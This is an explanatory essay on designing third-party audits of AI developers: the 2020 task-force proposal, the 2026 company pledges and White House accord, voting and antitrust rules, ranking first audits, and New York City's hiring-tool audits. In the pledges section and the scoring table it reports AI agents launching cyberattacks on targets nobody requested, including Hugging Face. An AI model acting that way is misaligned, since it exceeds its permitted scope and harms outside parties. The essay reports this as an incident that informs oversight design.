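# Task forces for third-party AI audits: what to audit first, how to protect trade secrets, who pays, and how to set standards that can change

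## Third-party AI audits and the 2020 proposal for a task force

In a third-party audit, someone independent of an organisation systematically checks its claims or conduct against stated criteria. Such audits are well established in finance, where outside accountants examine companies' books, and in air travel, but they are new in artificial intelligence (AI). Developers, the companies that build AI systems, still do much of the testing of their own products. A customer or government that wants to know whether a developer keeps its promises often has little evidence beyond the developer's word.

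*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed a task force to work out how AI audits could run and who could fund them. The report grew out of a 2019 workshop and involved several dozen people from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. The matter became pressing in September 2026, when the leaders of six American technology companies promised at the White House to work with outside auditors. Nobody had yet settled what those auditors would see, whom they would report to or who would pay them.

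### Audits, evaluations and inspections

Brundage and colleagues opened their report with several questions, including whether a user can verify how well a new AI system for translating sensitive documents protects privacy. Suppose a law firm wants to use such a system, and the developer promises to delete every document after translating it and never to train the system on customers' text. The firm cannot look inside the developer's computers, but an auditor could do so under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor might take a sample of last month's documents, search the developer's storage and backups for surviving copies, and compare the training data with customers' files. The audit uses the developer's own two promises as its criteria, and the firm learns the result without seeing anyone else's documents.

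The developer's own staff could do an internal review by following the same steps, and they would know the systems better. Their review can find real faults, but they are paid by the company whose promise they are checking, so the law firm would again have to take the company's word.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An evaluator of the translation system might check whether it ever reproduces passages from other customers' documents. Finding such passages would be strong evidence against the promise about training, but the promise might still be false if none appeared, and no number of test questions can reveal a copy on a backup disk. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit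 that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, also told NPR that it is hard to be sure the results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. An evaluation can therefore be only one part of an audit.

Government inspectors act under a law and can typically demand records and impose penalties. Private auditors get only the access that a developer grants by contract or must grant by law, and they can only report what they find. Brundage and colleagues wanted private auditing to complement government regulation and warned against treating it as a substitute.

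### The problem in 2020

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published ethical principles. Brundage and colleagues thought these did little to build trust, because the principles were not binding, it was often unclear what actions followed from them, and outsiders could not tell whether a developer was keeping to them. Airline passengers, they observed, rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind a manufacturer's safety publicity, not on the publicity itself. They wanted AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. "We delete your documents within a day" is such a claim, but "We respect your privacy" is too vague to test.

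Secrecy makes developers' claims hard to check, and part of it is justified. Developers hold commercial secrets, other people's personal information, and systems that somebody could misuse. Publishing everything would let outsiders check every claim, but it would also do harm. A developer that simply prefers to avoid scrutiny can give the same reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't tell the two cases apart. An auditor can address this by examining the private information under secure conditions and telling everyone else whether the claim is accurate. Brundage and colleagues said the auditor must have enough information about the system and strong reputational and professional reasons to be truthful. Much of the later argument about AI audits is over how to meet one or the other of these conditions.

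The report left the institutional design wide open. Its authors listed four quite different forms that auditing could take:

- an independent body audits, with government-backed power to police and punish;
- several government agencies audit, entirely within government;
- a private expert organisation audits, or a group of them;
- the developer audits itself and publishes some of the results.

The list is broader than the paper's definition of third-party auditing, which requires an external and independent auditor. It includes self-auditing with disclosure, which doesn't meet that definition no matter how much is disclosed. The government-run versions are close to inspection. In 2026, the companies promised the private version.

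The 2020 proposal was equally broad about what to audit. An auditor could examine the level of privacy protection, the extent and methods of a developer's testing for safety, security or ethical problems, or the sources of the developer's data and labour. The proposal suggested auditing autonomous vehicles and medical AI for safety and security, and search engines and recommendation systems for harmful biases. Each of these systems has a fairly specific job, so it is easier to define failure for them than for the general-purpose models that auditors face in 2026, which people use for almost anything.

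Brundage and colleagues noted that there were no established techniques for auditing AI in 2020, and pointed to methods from other safety-critical fields, such as the Claims-Arguments-Evidence framework. Under that framework, an organisation states a claim, gives the argument for it and attaches the evidence supporting the argument. For the translation service, the organisation would claim that no customer text survives, argue that text can persist in only three named places, and provide a search of each as evidence. An auditor can then challenge any of these steps, for instance by finding a fourth place. The framework suits a fast-changing technology because it does not fix in advance which kinds of evidence count.

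Auditors also need to be kept honest. The 2020 proposal notes that reputation partly does this in financial accounting, because firms prefer to hire credible auditors. It also considers licensing, with a standard course of training for every AI auditor, but doubts that this is feasible. AI methods and applications vary so much that one qualification might certify very little. The proposal treats a narrower licence as more plausible, perhaps for adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers make AI systems fail.

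### The task force, its three questions and the money

The recommendation itself is one sentence long. It calls on a coalition of interested parties to set up a task force that would "research options for conducting and funding third party auditing of AI systems". It came first in a list of ten, ahead of proposals on matters such as incident reporting and secure hardware. The coalition was to include AI developers along with others such as civil society organisations and policymakers, and Brundage and colleagues gave the task force three questions to explore:

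1. Which domains or applications should auditors start with?
2. How should auditors and developers handle sensitive intellectual property?
3. How can audits balance the need for standardisation with the need for flexibility as the technology changes?

Collaboration looked promising to them partly because the same audit process could serve many laboratories and countries.

The recommendation mentions funding, but none of the three questions covers it. Just before the recommendation, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* says that somebody would have to bear the cost and lists the audited companies, large firms in the industry and taxpayers as candidates, without choosing among them. Its main concern about funding is how to start a process that could sustain itself and grow. The closest it comes to an answer is a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcomes and private bodies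 compete to provide the oversight.

It makes sense to treat money as a fourth question because the answers to the other three depend on it. Standards that require longer testing cost more to apply, as do secure rooms and computers for handling trade secrets, and a small budget means leaving some systems out. The source of the money matters as much as the amount. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report to make worries, "Is my business going to dry up?"

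### Who takes part

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta build the models, hold the information auditors need and, where no law applies, decide whom to let in. Non-profit evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The best known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research. These organisations are small, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Commercial assessors range from start-ups such as Vals AI, with about 30 employees, to the large consulting firm Accenture. Regulators are only starting to write auditing duties into law. Illinois, for example, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage now leads AVERI, an institute devoted to AI auditing. Its January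 2026 paper, "Frontier AI Auditing", proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit can give.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies should slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. Amodei (2026) wrote that two developments had persuaded him. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to write a report on the incident, and METR said it took no payment for the work, according to CNBC.

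Amodei's first step was embedded evaluators, because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI company for a period, with access to internal systems and staff. Amodei wanted the access to be "ongoing" and "employee-like". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training processes and its finished models. In another passage, which The Indian Express quoted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". This is much broader than evaluation in the narrow sense and close to what Brundage and colleagues meant by an audit, except that the evaluators' access is ongoing.

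Anthropic committed to the step without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the same day that his company would also have "independent evaluators with employee-like access", as Morris reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. Amodei cited a precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Anthropic's evaluators also work among employees, but their powers are less comparable, because bank supervisors answer to the state and Anthropic's evaluators came in at the company's invitation.

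Six days later Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded partner. In a statement quoted by CNBC, Anthropic said that the field had not yet agreed on what embedded evaluators should see or how they should present their results, and that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". The 2020 proposal had put intellectual property, standards and funding on the task force's agenda. OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its own assessors in October, and its agreements followed in November.

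In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the commitment but judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving the full employee-like access it implied, in part because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

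### The White House accord

The pledges spread to more of the industry on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official name for AI. Later government statements list xAI under SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

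The one-page accord describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. The company also works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they uncover. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

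The accord's signatories agreed only to meet and develop standards. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. CNBC found that funding, access and lines of reporting were all unresolved. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also loose, since a company could hire a firm that is good at testing models but has never examined an organisation's conduct.

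It is also unclear what "independent" requires. On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers had signed a letter with a minimum definition, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Under that definition, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. NPR reported that Accenture also has a deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, so Accenture would probably fail the condition on other business.

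The accord also leaves a gap on evaluation time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, recently agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. It got four and cut back the scope of its assessment, according to NPR. Nothing in the accord would have given it more time. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

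The accord also came without dates. The signatories agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force. Unlike the coalition that Brundage and colleagues had in mind, this task force is a government body, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies' minimum internal standards for their safety controls are due on 31 January 2027. The auditors will thus start work before the companies have to settle the criteria for judging those controls, which each company will write for itself. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

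## Who sits on a task force, what it decides and what it hands over

Under the White House accord, each company writes its own criteria and hires its own auditor. The task force that Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 would do much of this work once for all companies, with outsiders taking part. They listed questions for it to answer but didn't write a charter, so whoever sets one up must still decide who convenes it, who sits on it, how it votes, who pays for it and when it ends. Nobody appears to have founded a body in direct response to the recommendation, although several bodies have taken on parts of the job.

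### The convener and the seats

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) promised a consortium to build up a profession of AI assurance. AI assurance is the British term for checking that AI systems are trustworthy, which includes auditing them. The consortium started work in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*.

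The industry can also convene its own group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Its members know their own systems better than any outsider does and can carry out what they agree on. But auditors would examine every member, so outsiders have little reason to trust auditing rules that the Forum writes alone.

AVERI, the institute that Brundage launched in January 2026, is closest to the 2020 proposal in its people and purpose. It works on standards and policy for auditing but does no audits, so it doesn't compete for the work it helps define. However, it depends on donations and can only persuade, while a government can turn a report into law.

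A task force's membership affects what it notices. At the launch of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation in September 2026, UNICEF's AI chief, Henrietta Ridley, said children's experience of AI varies with their age, language and culture. Most evaluation methods were designed without children in mind, according to UNICEF's *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026). A committee of developers and security specialists could easily leave systems that children use off its list of first audits.

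The United Nations has filled two AI bodies in very different ways. Its AI for Good Global Commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but no civil society groups or academics. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported an open letter protesting at this. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear when a technology fails those people. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They were chosen through an independent review from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. Members who serve in a personal capacity can say what they think but can't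 commit their employers to anything, so a task force that wants developers to give auditors access needs at least some members who can make that commitment.

The British consortium kept developers out of its core. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists eight core members:

- BCS itself;
- the national accreditation service;
- the British Standards Institution (BSI);
- the National Physical Laboratory;
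- the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology;
- the Chartered Quality Institute;
- two independent experts.

Companies sit in a separate advisory group under the trade association techUK. techUK argued in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that industry's insight should reach every strand of the work.

Even without developers, the group includes organizations with a stake in its decisions. BSI already sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, and BCS had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before the government put it in charge of a group that will design a registration process. People who know a field usually have a stake in it, so neither interest is improper, but a conflict-of-interest policy that covers only AI companies would miss both.

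### Votes, conflicts of interest and expenses

Suppose a task force has 15 seats: four for developers, three for auditing organisations, three for civil society groups, three for independent specialists and two for public officials. If decisions must be unanimous, every developer has a veto. If decisions need only a simple majority, the other 11 members can outvote the developers on everything, but the developers can ignore any standard that the law doesn't require them to follow.

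A two-thirds rule looks like a fair compromise. Ten votes carry a proposal and six block it, so the four developers cannot block anything alone, but they can if two auditors join them. Auditors depend on developers for access and contracts. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It would be safer for developers and auditors to abstain from votes on who pays and picks auditors. That would leave eight voters, six of whom must agree.

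Task force members who are outvoted should be able to publish their reasons for disagreeing. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter signed by researchers (18 September 2026), asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. A task force could adopt the same rule for its own members.

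The letter's conditions on ownership, other business and payment would disqualify every developer, so they cannot apply to all members. They would suit the chair, the staff and the independent specialists. Everyone else could declare shares, consulting income and job offers, and leave the room when these are relevant to a decision. For people who change jobs, a task force could borrow a rule from California's new auditor law. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the law bars people from auditing a company if they were responsible there for the subject of the audit in the past 12 months. The British consortium may have rules of this kind, but BCS's public description of its members and tasks doesn't include a voting rule or a conflicts policy.

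The group needs a few staff, a lawyer, and a trial audit or two, which cost little compared with regular audits. In California a state agency did the work, and the British science department supports its consortium. If developers contribute, they should pay the full sum before the work starts. Otherwise a company that dislikes the first draft can threaten to withhold the next instalment.

### What rival companies may discuss

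The developers on a task force are competitors, so antitrust law limits what they may agree on. Brundage and colleagues explain in an appendix to their 2020 report that US courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those that fix prices or output, rig bids or divide up a market. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", examining the business concerned to decide whether the agreement unreasonably restrains competition.

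Good intentions are a poor defence for restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and courts have consistently rejected similar appeals to safety. Brundage and colleagues add that the authorities accept that collaboration between rivals can have real benefits, such as spreading useful know-how. The authorities weigh these benefits against possible harms, including less competition on price, more uniform products and slower progress.

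An auditing task force would often come close to these limits. If the developers agreed on the most they would pay an auditor, they would be buyers fixing a price. A shared rule that auditors must have a model for 20 days before its release could look like a limit on output. A shared list of auditors whom no member will hire might amount to a boycott. Even discussion without an agreement can cause problems, because rivals who reveal unpublished strategies or research plans to each other may find it easier to stop competing.

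Brundage and colleagues recommend setting out exactly what members can and cannot share. For a task force, the working rules might be these:

- An antitrust lawyer approves each agenda and attends each meeting.
- Companies send release dates, prices and audit costs to the staff only, who show members combined figures.
- Members who don't work for developers settle any recommended fee or waiting period.
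- Each company decides by itself whether to adopt the result.

Combined figures need care because if only two companies report what an audit cost, each can work out the other's figure from the average. American companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, which is slow but safer than guessing. Other countries have their own competition laws, and the largest developers would need to comply with several of them.

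### When the work ends

A task force on AI audits needs an end date and a successor, because AI standards will need revision long after it disbands. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures eventually had both. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, created it in December 2015 with Michael Bloomberg as chair. Its 32 members came from banks, insurers, pension funds, large industrial companies, accounting firms and credit rating agencies. Many of them would later have to write, check or use the disclosures they were designing.

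They published their recommendations in June 2017, listing 11 things a company should tell investors about climate risk. Following them was voluntary. The group then spent six years promoting the recommendations and counting the companies that complied. It disbanded in October 2023, and the IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, took over the monitoring. The foundation's sustainability board had by then built the recommendations into a formal standard that governments can make compulsory.

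In the climate group's last count, of public companies' reports for 2022, 58% covered at least five of the 11 items but only 4% covered all of them. That is respectable for a voluntary standard, but an audit requires more of a company than disclosure does. The climate group asked companies to describe themselves, while an auditor is an outsider who might find something they had left out. A voluntary audit standard would probably spread more slowly, or in a weaker form, unless a law or large customers backed it.

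### Four documents and the order of writing them

By its last day, the task force should have a ranked list of first audits, a protocol for giving auditors access, a funding plan and a procedure for revising the standards. Assigning each document to a separate subcommittee would work badly because the choice of the first audit shapes the other three.

Different audits need different evidence and different auditors. One candidate is an audit of a developer's claim that its released model refuses to help people make biological weapons. The auditors would need the model, preferably with its safeguards both on and off, and a few biologists who can recognise a dangerous answer. Another candidate is an audit of whether the developer followed its safety framework (its published rules for judging and limiting severe risks) while it was training the model. For that, the auditors would need test records,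 internal messages, interviews with staff and perhaps checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They would also need secure premises and people who know how to investigate an organisation. The second audit would take longer and cost more, and a firm that did the first one well might lack the skills for it.

Later decisions can also force changes to earlier ones. If the likely funding won't cover the second audit, the group has to narrow that audit or move it down the list, so it should expect to work through its decisions at least twice.

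A group that postpones the choice has a much harder job. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn that evaluating AI models properly takes experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. They say audits should also look at the incentives inside the company. No small auditor could cover all of these areas. The British consortium's task is nearly as broad. In its first year it is to produce a skills framework and a map of the information assurers need, both for AI assurance in general. The British government decided against certifying assurance methods for now, partly because a certificate might imply agreement where none exists and would make methods harder to update. It also suggested auditing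 as the first specialism to certify.

The following twelve-month plan is for a hypothetical task force. It starts in January 2027, when the auditors that companies have promised to hire should be in place.

- **January and February.** The convener appoints the chair and staff. Members declare their interests and adopt the antitrust rules. The staff collect the internal safety standards that the accord's signatories owe by 31 January.
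- **March.** Members rank the possible first audits and choose one to try out.
- **April and May.** A working group drafts the access protocol for that audit, lists the skills it requires and estimates its cost. It compares notes with California, which must publish its criteria for approving auditors by 1 May.
- **June to August.** Two auditors try the protocol at two different developers.
- **September.** The staff replace the estimated costs with real ones, and the members who are free to vote on money draft the funding plan.
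- **October.** The group publishes all four drafts for comment.
- **November and December.** Members vote, publish the final documents with any dissents, and hand them to a permanent body that has already agreed to take them.

The trial is the part most likely to run late. OpenAI needed about two months to reach agreements with its embedded evaluators, so the staff would have to start negotiating contracts in April, before the protocol is finished. One month for comments is also short. California's earlier expert group on AI published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June, after public feedback (Governor of California, 2025).

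### What California's experts produced

California's newer group had far less time. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026 and set a deadline of 16 November, 59 days later. Mondaq reported that the order gave the group four main ideas to consider: auditors stationed inside the labs of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models); independent checks of those companies' safety frameworks and risk reports; a shutdown switch for dangerous models; and wider reporting of incidents.

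The group had four members, none of whom represented a developer or an auditing firm. Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich are scholars who have held or advised on government technology posts. Jason Goldman is a former Google and Twitter executive, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor who studies AI regulation and co-wrote the 2020 report.

The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of its deadline, and the governor released it two days later. Its authorship is less clear. CalMatters attributed the recommendations to the panel, but according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency developed the report and consulted the experts, along with the state's emergency office. Under that arrangement, the experts advised and officials wrote the report, so the group needed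 no voting rule. The group was also much more limited than the joint task force proposed in 2020.

The report describes a system in which the state would set baseline requirements for safety, security and transparency. Licensed private auditors, which California calls independent verification organisations, would turn these requirements into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News reported in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This system resembles the "regulatory market" in the 2020 report.

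The report answers the other questions in less detail. It covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage or theft. That sets the broad subject of the first audits but not their order. Auditors would get "sufficient" access, a term that still has to be defined. On payment, the report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would stop developers from choosing their own. It also proposes a surcharge on audit fees, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, so the surcharge would make audits more expensive without funding any.

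The report binds no one until the legislature acts, and legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December. Anthropic's head of global affairs, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report had moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward, but his statement does not commit Anthropic to anything. California got its report in two months partly because it did not have to bargain with companies, which also means that no company has agreed to it.

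### Capture by industry, and the case for pilots

Critics of a mixed task force expect the companies to capture it. Developers would hardly need to outvote anyone, because they know which internal records exist and how hard it is to show them safely, and the other members mostly have to take their word for it. A developer could call a useful record too sensitive to share, or steer the group towards a first audit that it is sure to pass. Auditors may not object. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's auditor registry, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

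Giving developers a minority of seats and no vote on money helps with part of this. Publishing drafts also helps, because engineers who have left a company can point out where it has exaggerated a difficulty. Leaving developers out would protect the group better, but the group would then write an access protocol without the people who know where the evidence is. The climate group shows that members with a stake in the result can still write a standard that regulators later adopt. That evidence is limited, though, because banks and investors in the group wanted the information that other members had to provide. On an AI task force, the customers, insurers and officials who want audits would need enough seats to have the same influence.

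A more practical objection to task forces is that people learn auditing by doing it. METR has run a pilot with four companies, and embedded evaluators already work in Anthropic's offices. A committee that met in 2020 might have spent its year on autonomous vehicles and medical systems and had little to offer today's auditors. SecureBio learned something about contracts from its shortened test of the Astra model that a committee would not have thought to ask about.

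Auditors don't automatically learn from each other's work. The company usually chooses the auditor, the scope and the time allowed, and the contract may keep the lessons private. Bauer-Kahan also worries that testing may be meant more to reassure the public than to find problems. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. Somebody has to collect and compare those results. Developers and evaluators experimented for six years without a task force, and Anthropic still had no common standards to follow when it brought in Accenture. This suggests that separate pilots won't produce a standard by themselves, though it doesn't prove that a task force would have done better, because nobody tried one. A convener could connect pilots to the task force by giving a developer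 a seat only if it hosts a trial audit and lets the auditor publish the audit's terms.

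## Choosing which AI systems to audit first

The convener of a task force linked to pilot audits has to specify which systems the pilots should cover. Brundage and colleagues suggested candidates in 2020 but gave no way to rank them, and the AI agents that laboratories use for their own work have since become candidates too. Ranking is hard mainly because auditors tend to be least equipped to examine the systems that could do the most damage.

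### Six criteria

Two criteria concern harm. Severity covers how bad the worst plausible failure would be and whether anyone could undo it. Exposure is the number of people a system affects, including people who never chose to use it, such as job applicants whose CVs it sorts.

Three more criteria concern feasibility. A standard is checkable if two auditors working separately would agree on whether a system meets it. Access depends on who holds the evidence and whether a law or contract lets the auditor see it. The supply of qualified auditors varies widely between fields. Conventional computer security has a mature auditing trade, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI, in a handful of non-profits and government institutes.

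The sixth criterion is how much auditors would learn from the first audit that they could use in later ones. Evaluators can't take every job, and according to the same paper, they already choose partly by expected risk and partly by what they would learn, for example from a company that lets them try a new kind of access. A task force should give learning more weight than a single evaluator would, because it can share what it learns with everyone else.

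The list leaves out the likelihood of harm because hardly anyone can estimate it well for new systems, and a first audit is one way to do so.

### A worked example with invented scores

The table gives four hypothetical candidates invented scores from 1 (a weak reason to audit it first) to 5 (a strong one). The candidates are a tool that ranks job applicants, a device that reads medical scans, a system that recommends videos, and the AI agents that a frontier laboratory uses for its own research.

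| Invented scores | Hiring tool | Medical device | Recommendation system | Agents in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of possible harm | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Number of people exposed | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Checkable standard | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Access for auditors | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Qualified auditors | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lessons for later audits | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Total, equal weights | 20 | **21** | 17 | 18 |
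| Total, severity counted three times | 24 | 27 | 23 | **28** |
| Total, feasibility counted three times | **44** | 43 | 29 | 28 |

The severity scale must leave room for disasters that affect thousands of people at once, so a device that might misread one patient's scan gets only a 3. The agents get a 5 for severity because they could do damage far outside the laboratory, as the attacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 suggested. They get a 1 for standards because nobody has agreed on a testable description of safe behaviour for a large group of agents. Their access score is higher because METR's pilot with four companies showed that laboratories will let some outsiders in. The recommendation system's low score for standards might rise in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to have their compliance audited, as *Auditing the Use of Language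 Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes.

With equal weights, the medical device comes first. If severity counts more than two and a half times as much as each other criterion, the agents overtake it. If the three feasibility criteria (standard, access and auditors) each count more than double, the hiring tool overtakes the device. Whoever sets the weights therefore has a good deal of control over which system comes first, so members should agree on them before seeing any scores. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because three of the six criteria measure feasibility, which gives it half of the total weight.

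The medical device ranks first or second under all three weightings. A group that can't agree on weights might reasonably prefer such a candidate to one that ranks first under one weighting and low under the others.

Adding up scores also hides weaknesses that high scores elsewhere can't make up for. Without a standard, an auditor can't reach a finding, however dangerous the system is. One remedy is to require at least a 2 on every criterion, which would exclude the agents. Another is to replace a claim that an auditor can't test, such as "our agents are safe", with a narrower one that an auditor could, such as "we log every action our agents take, and a person reviews every alert within a day". If that raised the agents' score for standards from 1 to 4, they would tie with the medical device at 21 on equal weights. However, a company could pass the narrower audit and still have dangerous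 agents.

### New York City's choice of hiring tools

New York City chose automated hiring tools in 2021, when its council passed Local Law 144, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The law covers software that uses statistics or AI to score, classify or rank people, and that replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how often each group scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get that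 group's impact ratio.

Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 30 of 150 women (20%). The women's impact ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such limit. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law doesn't require them to act on the results. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The department doesn't approve auditors, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) observes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

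In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the notice to applicants. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ in other parts of the job market.

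About 95% of the employers had posted no audit, but nobody outside the companies can know how many of them were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might use one but think it exempt, or might have an audit that it keeps private. Because researchers can't tell which employers the law covers, they can count those that comply but not those that fail to, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

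The cause is the word "substantially". Under the city's rules, a tool assists substantially if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 60% of the weight and the interview 40% therefore needs an audit, while one that buys the same software but gives the score 45% and the interview 55% does not. Employers set these percentages themselves, and applicants have no way to check them. Of the 26 employers in the study that replied to emails from Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

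This narrowness was partly the result of lobbying. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry had got the definition narrowed so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also told them it was hard to get data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools. The law puts its duties on employers because the city has power over them, while most vendors are based elsewhere. But the vendor usually holds the model and its training data, so employers often can't give auditors what they need.

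Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The risk of publishing has probably grown since December 2025, when New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, whatever its intent, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

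The published audits also have problems. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every one they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. About 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the 2024 study's finding that nearly all individual ratios were above 0.8, because one audit contains many ratios. One auditor tested a tool on scores from a random number generator.

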